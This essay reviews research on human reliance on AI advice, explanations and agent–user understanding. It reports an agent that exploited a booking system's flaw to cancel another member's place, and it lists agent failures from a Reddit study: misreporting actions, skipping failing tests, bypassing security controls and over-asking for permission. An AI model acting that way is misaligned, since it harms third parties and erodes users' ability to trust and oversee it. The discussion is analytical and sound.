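log-odds of the AI being right, as the person sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

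Here b is the person's baseline trust and w is how strongly she responds to the confidence figure. After each round, both change in proportion to the gap between what she expected and what happened. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from roughly 0.5 to nearly 3. With these values, she would at first have taken a stated confidence of 60 per cent to mean that the AI had about a 70 per cent chance of being right. By the end, she would have put that chance at only about one in three. She trusts the AI less overall but pays more attention to its confidence, and a single trust rating would not show both changes.

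In the reversed group, 44 per cent of people still judged at most 60 per cent of the last 20 answers correctly, compared with less than 15 per cent in the other groups. They had mostly come to ignore the confidence figure and never learned to read it in reverse. Ignoring it is safer than believing it, but it meant they had to guess whether each answer was right.

These participants had an easier task than Marvin's players in one respect, because they had only one feature to watch, and using it perfectly would have made them right 97 per cent of the time. Users of real systems often wait weeks to learn whether an answer was right, or never learn. The participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have combined the two.

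### Guessing the boundary of a language model

A language model will attempt almost any request, so nobody can learn its error boundary by trying every kind. People have to generalise from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's beliefs about how it will do on others. The researchers collected data on these changes and found them predictable. They also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the questions people choose to give it.

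Suppose a clerk in a solicitor's office sees a small model miscount the days in a notice period. After that she uses it only to correct spelling, where it is right 99 times in 100. The office then buys a larger model, which explains a difficult clause well. She concludes that it can also count days and gives it that job, where it is right 95 times in 100. If each right answer saves £1 and each mistake costs £50, the office gains £49 per hundred tasks from the small model and loses £155 from the large one. The large model may well be better at both tasks, but it costs the office more because its good answer led the clerk to expect too much, whereas the small model's mistake on an easy task had made her careful.

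The 2024 study measured how people generalise on average, not how individuals differ. Its researchers expect these generalisations to change as people understand the models better. Models have also changed a great deal since then, so the finding shows that such a mismatch can occur, but not how large it is now.

People may still be able to learn where a language model fails, though some of the conditions that made Marvin hard to learn also apply here. A request in ordinary language has no short list of features, and the same request can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Developers also replace their models often, and each replacement may fail in different places. Someone who uses a model for everything will therefore probably never learn from experience everywhere it fails.

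But few people need to know the whole boundary. If the clerk uses one model for one kind of letter and checks each draft against the file, she has only a few features to watch and soon finds out when the model was wrong. Her situation is closer to the dots experiment, where people learned a good deal in 50 rounds. She has to start checking closely again whenever the developer replaces the model.

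### Knowing when without knowing why

A person can know a system's error boundary without knowing what causes the errors. Players learned that Marvin made mistakes on small circles, which it did only because the researchers had chosen that pattern. Bansal and colleagues distinguish how a system works from when it errs, and their players needed to know only when it erred. In Lee and See's terms, such knowledge is performance information with high resolution.

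Predictive knowledge can be more or less general. One of Cabrera and colleagues' participants, who had the AI's answers but no notes, wrote that the AI was good at recognising the main class of bird but might get the subclass wrong. That rule covers species the participant had never seen the AI confuse, though it doesn't explain why the AI confuses them.

Omar could predict more of the museum program's errors if he knew their cause. If he knows that it dates photographs by the clothes people are wearing, he can expect it to misdate a village pageant, or a wedding where the guests wore their grandparents' uniforms. He will accept its suggestions for both if he knows only that it misdates theatrical photographs.

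## Do explanations of individual answers help people rely on the right ones?

Omar had to see many photographs before he noticed that costumes lead the museum's program to wrong dates. He might not have needed to if the program had given a reason for each date. Suppose it dates a picture of a village pageant to the 1860s and gives the women's crinolines as the reason. Omar can see a motor bus behind the women, so he rejects the date, even if he has never thought about where the program fails.

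Much research on explainable AI rests on the hope that explaining individual answers will help people rely on the right ones. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) point out that this assumes people will study each explanation and use it to separate sound suggestions from faulty ones. Even careful readers can do this only if the reasons given for wrong answers usually look worse than the reasons given for right ones.

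Take Ruth, who dates half of the photographs correctly on her own. The program is right 80 per cent of the time, and suppose its reasons convince her for 90 per cent of the right dates. How much she learns from them depends on how often they also convince her when the date is wrong:

| Reasons for wrong dates convince her | Chance the date is right if she is convinced | Chance the date is right if she is not |
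|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 95% | 33% |
| 80% of the time | 82% | 67% |

In the first case, she should date the photograph herself whenever the program's reason fails to convince her, because she will be right half the time, compared with a third of the time if she accepts the program's date. In the second, the program is more accurate than she is even when its reason sounds weak, so she would do just as well if she ignored the reasons and accepted every date it gives.

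### Convincing either way

In several early experiments, people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but the explanations may not have been the reason. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments would have done even better without the people. In one experiment, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their score, even an uninformative explanation.

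Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online, and those who passed a screening test judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions. Participants were split into groups of about 100. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had counted most towards the AI's answer, and for law-school questions it was a short written argument. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

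On beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on this task or the others. On beer reviews and law-school questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

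Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got these reviews right, and the researchers suspect that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This is only a guess, but it fits the arithmetic for Ruth, since an explanation is most useful when its faults are easy to see.

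Better explanations did not help much. For some groups, one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrase in each review by hand, with no significant gain. The researchers also tried an "adaptive" method, which added the case for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they were no more accurate. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was lower, and being more doubtful in general did not help people identify the seven it got wrong.

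### Seeing the whole calculation

An explanation can contain far more than a few highlighted words. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 people used a model to help them estimate what New York apartments had sold for. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and added up the results. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000 to the estimate.

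Some participants saw this calculation and others saw only the resulting price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and every version of the model gave the same rounded price for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

Participants guessed the model's price before seeing it, which tested how well they understood the model rather than how well they felt they understood it. People who saw the two-feature calculation guessed best. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model than people who saw only an eight-feature model's prices, but they followed it no more closely. They should have followed it more, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. This is direct evidence against the idea that understanding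 a system makes people rely on it more, at least for a simple model whose past results they had already seen.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw a model's price gave higher estimates than people who had no model, and those who could also see the calculation corrected the model's price less than those who could not. This apartment was invented, so the estimates could not be checked against a true price. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the calculation also made worse estimates. Both results recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

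The likely cause is that people were busy reading the figures and overlooked the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared. Knowing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom helps people only if they notice how many bathrooms there are. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, treat how much information to show people as one of the field's unsolved problems, because too much can lead them to rely on the AI poorly.

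### Making people think first

If people overlook mistakes because they don't look closely, a system could prompt them to check more carefully. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea for AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with estimates of how each would change the carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

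Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. To make others think first, the researchers had them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The three methods worked about equally well.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source of carbohydrates, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
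| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Making people think first cut over-reliance by a quarter but didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right about a meal, people found the main source of carbohydrates about 67 per cent of the time if they had to think first and 72 per cent otherwise. Thinking first made them rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, so their losses on its right answers offset most of their gains on its wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

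The explanation contained a clue to each mistake. If the AI had missed the rice, its list of ingredients did not include rice, and anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. But most of the explanation consisted of carbohydrate and flavour figures about replacements for the wrong ingredient, which did not reveal the mistake.

Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people liked least the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes, but the evidence for it is limited. People who had to think first found the system significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and in wanting to use it were not significant. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but that could simply mean that trusting people check less. Thinking first may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who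 enjoy demanding thought chose the best replacement ingredient more often if they had to think first (11 per cent against 2), while the rest did not improve significantly. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the source of carbohydrates.

### When checking costs less than doing the work

People who accept an AI's answer without checking it may be making a reasonable choice. They could instead do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of each option against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously.

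The test case was a maze with four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. In an example with invented numbers, a right answer is worth 10 points and the AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Solving a small maze takes effort worth 1 point, and solving a large one takes 5. Checking a path the AI has highlighted on the maze takes 0.5, but if the path crosses a wall, the person still has to solve the maze. Checking written directions ("left, up, right…") against a large maze takes 3.

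| | Accept | Solve it alone | Check, then solve if wrong | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, no explanation | 8 | 9 | – | Solve alone |
| Small maze, highlighted path | 8 | 9 | 9.3 | Check |
| Large maze, no explanation | 8 | 5 | – | Accept |
| Large maze, written directions | 8 | 5 | 6 | Accept |
| Large maze, highlighted path | 8 | 5 | 8.5 | Check |
| Large maze, no explanation, right answer worth 50 | 40 | 45 | – | Solve alone |

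On the small maze, the explanation saves a little effort but doesn't reduce over-reliance, because the person would not have accepted the answer blindly anyway. On the large maze it changes what she does, but only if it is easy to check. In general, checking beats accepting when

cost of checking < (chance that the AI is wrong) × (value of a right answer − cost of solving)

and beats working alone when

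cost of checking < (chance that the AI is right) × (cost of solving)

For the large maze, these limits are 1 point and 4 points, so the highlighted path is easy enough to check and the written directions are not. If the AI were right 98 per cent of the time, the first limit would fall to 0.1 points, and even the highlighted path would not be worth checking. The person's best policy would then be to accept every answer, including the AI's few mistakes, but by the usual measure she would be over-relying completely.

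Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that was right on about 80 per cent of the mazes. On easy and medium mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On hard mazes, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Written directions led to more over-reliance than highlighted paths, although the two contain the same information. In a further analysis, written directions did no better than no explanation. People also followed wrong answers less often when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

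In the last study, participants could give up some of their pay for an explanation. They gave up more for highlighted paths on medium mazes than on easy ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions. The sums were tiny, since 100 of the study's credits were worth at most ten cents, but the preferences were as predicted.

A smaller exploratory study made the mistakes obvious by turning the path blue wherever it continued past a wall. None of the 15 people in that group followed a wrong answer. With so few people, the true rate may well be above zero, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always over-rely on an AI that explains itself.

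The account also fits the meal experiment. Accepting the AI's answer is attractive because it is quick, and a 30-second wait removes part of that advantage. The account fits the law-school questions too, because following an argument about one of the answers takes nearly as much effort as working through the question.

### Answers people can check

People could check the AI's maze answers by looking at its path, which crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and fully proved the answer whenever it was right. Most tasks don't allow this. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people and an AI do better together than either could alone only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare tasks whose answers are easy to check to a well-known class of problems in computer science. For example, finding a way to colour a large map with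 three colours so that no two neighbours match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking along the borders.

The form of an explanation doesn't determine whether it lets a reader check the AI's answer. In one example, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence about his birth in an article from a trusted source. Reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. In another, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer admires the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the review goes on to call the film terrible, which the reader can learn only by reading the rest.

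Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people check the answer. In all five cases where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people just the AI's answer and confidence helped as much as adding an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld had to judge whether each explanation made an answer checkable, and they did so when the experiments' results were already known. Their claim is also close to a truism, as they partly concede, because an explanation that helps people check answers will help them catch wrong ones. A prediction made in advance would be a better test, and they offer one about a maze with three exits, where the task is to say which exit is nearest. They expect that showing the path to the AI's chosen exit will not help, because the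 person would still have to work out the paths to the other two, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will.

Checking an explanation can also reveal a flaw in it without showing whether the answer is wrong. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, that route is impossible, but another route may lead to the same exit. If a program diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. The patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to read the scan herself.

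No explanation can verify a prediction about something that has not happened yet. Two people may submit identical loan applications, and then one repays and the other defaults. Even if a loan officer has a good explanation of the bank model's forecast, she can't tell from it which of them will repay. At best she can judge whether the forecast is reasonable.

### A hundred experiments together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

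Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and the AI performed together. Their combined performance depended on which of them was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

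Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. They point to Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on both birds and hotel reviews. On birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time when working alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On hotel reviews, they were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

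Combining people with AI can also fail because there was little to gain, as in one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Steyvers and Kumar suggest testing for this by using a statistical rule to combine the separate answers of people and AI. If the rule does better than people who make the final decision themselves, there was something to gain and those people missed it.

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to put less emphasis on explanations. But they recorded only whether participants saw an explanation, so a highlighted path through a maze counts the same as a list of influential words. If explanations help only when they make an answer checkable, and few of those in the experiments did so, the average effect would be close to zero even though some kinds work well. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and they note that they had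 too few experiments to tell whether explanations help in some combinations and not in others. Their finding is good evidence against expecting the usual kind of explanation to improve decisions, but much weaker evidence about explanations designed to help people check answers.

### When the stated reason is not the cause

A *faithful* explanation accurately represents the process that led to the answer. Many explanations only approximate that process. The highlighted words in the review experiment came from LIME, a method that fits a much simpler model to the AI's behaviour on inputs similar to the one being explained. The words that matter in the simpler model may differ slightly from the ones that influenced the AI's answer.

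On the law-school questions, the explanations had nothing to do with how the AI chose its answers. The researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanation of each right answer and wrote a supporting argument in the same style for each wrong one. Participants therefore read a competent argument whichever answer the AI chose.

Written reasons from language models can have the same weakness. A model can write a fluent argument for either a right or a wrong answer, and the reason it gives may not be what led to the answer. People do something similar. Fok and Weld cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's argument that people often reach an answer quickly by intuition and then justify it afterward.

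For a single decision, though, an unfaithful explanation can be perfectly useful. Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness in that case, and the experiments bear them out:

| | Did the explanation show how the system reached its answer? | Could people use it to check the answer? | Effect when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices, calculation visible | Yes, exactly | Hardly | People corrected a large mistake less |
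| Law-school questions, written argument | No, the researchers wrote it | Hardly | People were less accurate |
| Hard mazes, highlighted path | No, the AI was simulated | Yes | People followed it less |

The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits everyday experience. If the museum's program dates a photograph to 1931 and points to a calendar on the wall, Ruth can read the calendar. This helps her even if the program estimated the date from the tint of the paper and found the calendar afterwards. Similarly, a language model that cites a document gives its reader something to check, provided that the document exists, is reliable and supports the claim.

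Faithfulness matters when people use an explanation to predict what the system will do next. Suppose the program keeps giving clothes as its reason, as Ruth would, so she comes to feel that she and the program share a mental model. In fact it relies on the tint of the paper. Then the museum starts scanning its photographs in black and white. The program's dates become unreliable because the scans don't show the tint, but Ruth sees no reason to worry because the clothes are as visible as before.

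A researcher could have found this out by changing one feature of the photograph at a time. If removing the tint changes the program's date but its stated reason is still the women's hats, the hats cannot be the whole explanation. To test a language model the same way, the researcher adds a hint to the question, such as a note suggesting one of the answers, and checks whether the model changes its answer and whether its written reasons mention the hint. Ruth could not have found this out by reading the reasons more carefully, because each one was sensible on its own.

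## What must an AI agent understand about the person it works for?

In August 2026, an Australian man called Andrew became briefly famous for how his AI agent tried to get him into a gym class. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents, and used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent first found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a class later that week. The agent discovered that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, tried cancelling the place of the person at the top of the list, and succeeded.

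Andrew had moved from fourth to third. He told the agent to put the other person back, and it replied that it couldn't. It apologised and, at his request, drafted an email to warn the software's maker about the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*.

Most research on shared understanding examines what people know about a system. In this case, the problem was what the agent understood about Andrew. It had his goal right and understood the booking software better than he did, but it missed the limits on the task. He wanted a better place only by means the gym would accept, and not at another member's expense. The agent also misjudged who should decide whether to act. Andrew had asked if there was a way, and the agent treated the question as permission to try one.

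But the agent may already have had the relevant knowledge about these limits. If someone had asked the model whether Andrew would want a stranger's booking cancelled, it would very probably have answered no. If that knowledge didn't affect what the agent did, telling it more about Andrew might not have helped.

It is also not obvious what he should have told the agent. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) points out that nobody asking for a gym class thinks to add that the agent must not hack anything or remove anyone from a list.

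### Acting as expected, or changing what the person expects

Researchers in robot planning have worked on a related problem for years. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) distinguishes three models that a robot's planner can use: its own model of the task, its estimate of the person's model, and its estimate of what the person believes about the robot. When the robot's best plan differs from the one the person expects, it can follow the plan she expects, even if that plan is somewhat worse, or it can correct her beliefs so that its own plan makes sense to her, which is called model reconciliation.

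Suppose a hospital robot carries blood samples from a ward to the laboratory. A software update has just enabled it to call lifts, but the nurse who sends it doesn't know this. She also believes the basement tunnel is closed, although it has reopened. She therefore expects the robot to use the corridors, a 9-minute route. The route by lift and across the ground floor takes 6 minutes, and the route by lift and through the tunnel takes 5.

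The planner considers only routes that the nurse would think best once she had heard the explanation. Among those, it picks the one with the lowest value of

number of facts to explain + α × extra minutes compared with the fastest route

where α sets how much a lost minute matters compared with having to explain a fact.

| Route | Facts to explain | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
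| Corridors, 9 minutes | none | **0.8** | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Lift and ground floor, 6 minutes | the robot can call lifts | 1.2 | **1.5** | 3.0 |
| Lift and tunnel, 5 minutes | the robot can call lifts, and the tunnel is open | 2.0 | 2.0 | **2.0** |

If time hardly matters, the robot takes the corridors and explains nothing. If time matters a great deal, it takes the fastest route and explains both facts. If time matters somewhat, it explains one fact and takes a minute longer than the fastest route. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest this kind of compromise for a robot that has just been updated, so that it doesn't alarm its user with all its new abilities at once. A Mars rover would have reason to act as expected because it can send little data. The drawback of acting as expected is that the nurse's understanding stays wrong.

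Sometimes a robot can't do what the person expects. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down. That person is missing three facts: the robot must tuck its arm to move, it must lower its torso to move, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

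The first fact is enough, because once she knows it, "pick up, tuck, move, put down" is the shortest plan she can think of. The second fact is also true but wouldn't help on its own, because she would expect the robot to crouch and still see no reason to tuck the arm.

The smallest sufficient explanation can also stop being sufficient. If she later learns that the robot must lower its torso, but not that tucking the arm does this, the plan will look wrong to her again. Explaining the first and third facts together prevents that but makes the explanation longer.

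These calculations assume that the planner already has a model of what the nurse believes, in the same format as its own model, and that she can work out the best plan as well as it can. In practice, the planner would have to learn what she believes, and she may not plan perfectly.

A more serious obstacle to applying model reconciliation to the gym is that the agent's model needed correcting, rather than Andrew's. The agent told Andrew that the software had no check on cancelling other people's reservations, and he then understood exactly how he had moved up the list. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person may respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model, but their method computes changes only to the person's model. They also simplify the trade-off between acting as expected and explaining by treating the person as an observer and leaving her own goals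 out of the planning.

### When both sides have a picture of the other

Evidence that shared understanding helps people work together goes beyond Lim and Klein's study of combat teams. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus among the work that links what team members jointly know to how well they coordinate and perform. That link concerns performance, not trust, and everyone in a human team starts with some idea of what other people want.

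The most direct test with an AI is an experiment by Walsh and Feigh (2023) of the Georgia Institute of Technology, in which people made decisions with an AI's help. *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams* presents the preliminary results. Walsh and Feigh varied what the person and the AI each knew about the task and about each other, and used a quiz to check that people had learned what their group was meant to learn.

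| What was missing | Effect on score | Effect on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the person's picture of the task | 12.8% lower | No significant effect |
| The person's picture of the AI, and part of her picture of the task | 22.2% lower | No significant effect |
| The AI's picture of the person | 5.3% lower, not significant | 8.3 seconds and 5.2 clicks more |

Scores depended most on whether people understood the AI, while the AI's model of them mainly saved them work. People who understood an AI that had no model of them could make up for this, but they spent longer and clicked more. When the AI had a model of the person but the person didn't understand the AI, scores were significantly lower and varied much more than when each had a model of the other.

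The AI "with a model of the user" aimed for the best score for the team, while the AI without one aimed for its own best score. The time people saved may therefore have come from giving the AI the right goal rather than more information about them. The result is useful to someone in Andrew's position either way, but it isn't clear evidence that a system needs a detailed model of its user.

Walsh and Feigh also tested whether a program could identify people's decision styles from their behaviour on a map-based task. It sorted the styles into two types, with an error rate of 8 per cent for a map of Chicago and 19 per cent for one of Houston. A program can learn from how someone searches a map what kind of help might suit her, but it can learn very little about what she would refuse to do to get a better result.

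They reported scores, time, effort and workload, but not trust. *Let's Think Together!*, by Schelble and colleagues, measured both trust and performance. Teams of three, with zero, one or two AI members, handled simulated emergencies with scarce resources. People trusted their AI teammates less than human ones and felt that the team had less shared understanding. The similarity of members' mental models varied without a consistent pattern. Stating goals explicitly was particularly helpful for the human-AI teams, which gives some support for telling an agent its user's goals instead of leaving it to infer them.

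Some of the gap may come from what people believe about AI. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024) describes an interview study by Musick and colleagues in which participants felt that an AI teammate, which was actually a person posing as an AI, got in the way of a shared understanding. The paper also says that no study had yet quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance. The preliminary Georgia Tech results do report such a link.

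There is less direct evidence about trust. Lindley and colleagues mention a 2018 study by Hanna and Richards, which found that shared mental models were positively associated with trust and commitment when people worked with virtual agents. But the trust may have come first, if people who trusted the agent communicated more with it and so developed shared mental models.

In 2017, Scheutz and colleagues proposed that robots store goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicitly, where people can check them. Lindley and colleagues say such designs mostly come from controlled settings with a specific task and a known team. Andrew's agent did not have a specific task or a known team.

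### Approving a plan

An agent and its user can compare their understanding of a task simply by having the agent show its plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model by then. In a simulation, the agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some could do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

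Three of the initial plans were flawed, but people mostly missed the flaws and trusted the plans anyway. Depending on the group, their trust matched the quality of the plan between 3 and 27 per cent of the time on tasks with flawed plans, and between 75 and 97 per cent of the time on tasks with correct plans. Being able to edit the plan did not make their trust more accurate on any task.

The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. Between 80 and 89 per cent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it, and it failed every time. They had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but the plan matched how they understood the task, and the flaw was in how the agent would turn the words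 into actions.

The other flawed plans are weaker evidence that people trusted wrongly. He and colleagues counted trust as mistaken whenever a plan fell short of the top quality rating. The credit-card plan fell short, but when nobody could edit it, it still led to the right result at least 72 per cent of the time, so someone who trusted it to work was usually right.

Taking part had mixed effects on the results:

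- Editing rescued the currency task for some people, but only 10 to 13 per cent of attempts succeeded.
- Editing made the three correct plans slightly worse on average. On the alarm task, the success rate fell significantly.
- Watching the execution helped with a trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an unsuitable itinerary. The success rate was 22 to 23 per cent with supervision and 3 to 6 per cent without.

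Between 47 and 56 per cent of tasks succeeded in each of the four groups. The differences were not significant, and taking part made the work more demanding. Newer models should write better plans, but a rare flaw in a fluent plan might be harder to spot than a common flaw.

A plan could have prevented the gym incident if it had included the line "cancel the booking of the person in first place". The line "test the booking system", which is roughly how the agent later described its actions, would have been little use.

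### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected failures of this kind from 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. They included cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user did not expect or want, but not cases where it wasn't capable of the work. A language model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

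| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without getting anywhere |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misreporting | 17.3% | It reports an action that it never took |
| Limits of its authority | 15.7% | It does something consequential without asking |
| Social behaviour | 6.8% | It gives in to the user against the evidence |
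| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the goal | 1.9% | It skips failing tests so that the rest pass |

The gym agent would fit several categories on the list, including going beyond the task, bypassing a security control and failing to ask first. The list also includes asking too often, because some users complained of agents that kept requesting permission when they should have got on with the work. An agent therefore needs some idea of which decisions its user wants to make herself, since asking everyone more often would please Andrew but annoy other users.

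In 11.5 per cent of the failures, the agent departed from the agreed or expected course, so approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

These shares describe what people post about, mostly in programming communities. To learn how common the failures are, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the categories. The frequencies on Reddit did not correlate with what these users had experienced. Fifteen of the 17 people asked about it had used an agent that gave in to them too easily, while 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control.

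People tended to expect the categories they judged more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured what users actually notice. If the opinions are right, though, the survey will understate the worst failures, because people can't report failures they missed. Andrew, for example, knew about the cancelled booking only because the agent told him.

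The long-term remedy users proposed most often was changing their instructions, at 36 per cent of proposals. After failures involving the limits of the agent's authority, they tended instead to change what it could access or do without asking. After the agent misreported something, they tended to check its work themselves.

### Giving reasons or setting rules

After the incident, Andrew could give his agent a standing rule such as "Never cancel another member's booking." That covers what happened, but not booking months ahead or sending the gym's server a request every second in case a place comes free. He could instead give a reason, such as "I'd like to get into the morning class, but I want to be fair to the other members and keep on good terms with the gym." An agent that acts on this reason would avoid all three behaviors.

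Recording the reason for an instruction also helps when circumstances change. Lindley and colleagues point out that plans and goals can stay in an agent's files after their significance has changed. If Andrew's file contains only "book the 7 a.m. class", the agent will keep booking it after he moves to a late shift. If the file adds "so that I can be at work by nine", then when his calendar changes, the agent has reason to ask whether he still wants the class.

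Anthropic takes this approach on a larger scale in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The company generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and it explains the reasons for what it asks. Its reasoning is that rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm if a model follows them rigidly where they no longer serve their purpose. It also asks Claude to consider more than the literal request, including the person's deeper aim and the unstated standards a good result should meet. Andrew's wish not to push anyone off a list would be one such standard. The constitution states what Anthropic intends but isn't evidence that the approach works, and the gym agent ran on a Claude model.

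Other evidence is indirect. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which giving agents files of background information raised running costs but generally didn't make them more successful. Such files needn't contain reasons, so the finding is mainly evidence against the idea that more context is always better. They also cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues, which found that language models do less than people to establish mutual understanding in conversation. An agent that assumes it has understood a reason may confidently act on a misunderstanding.

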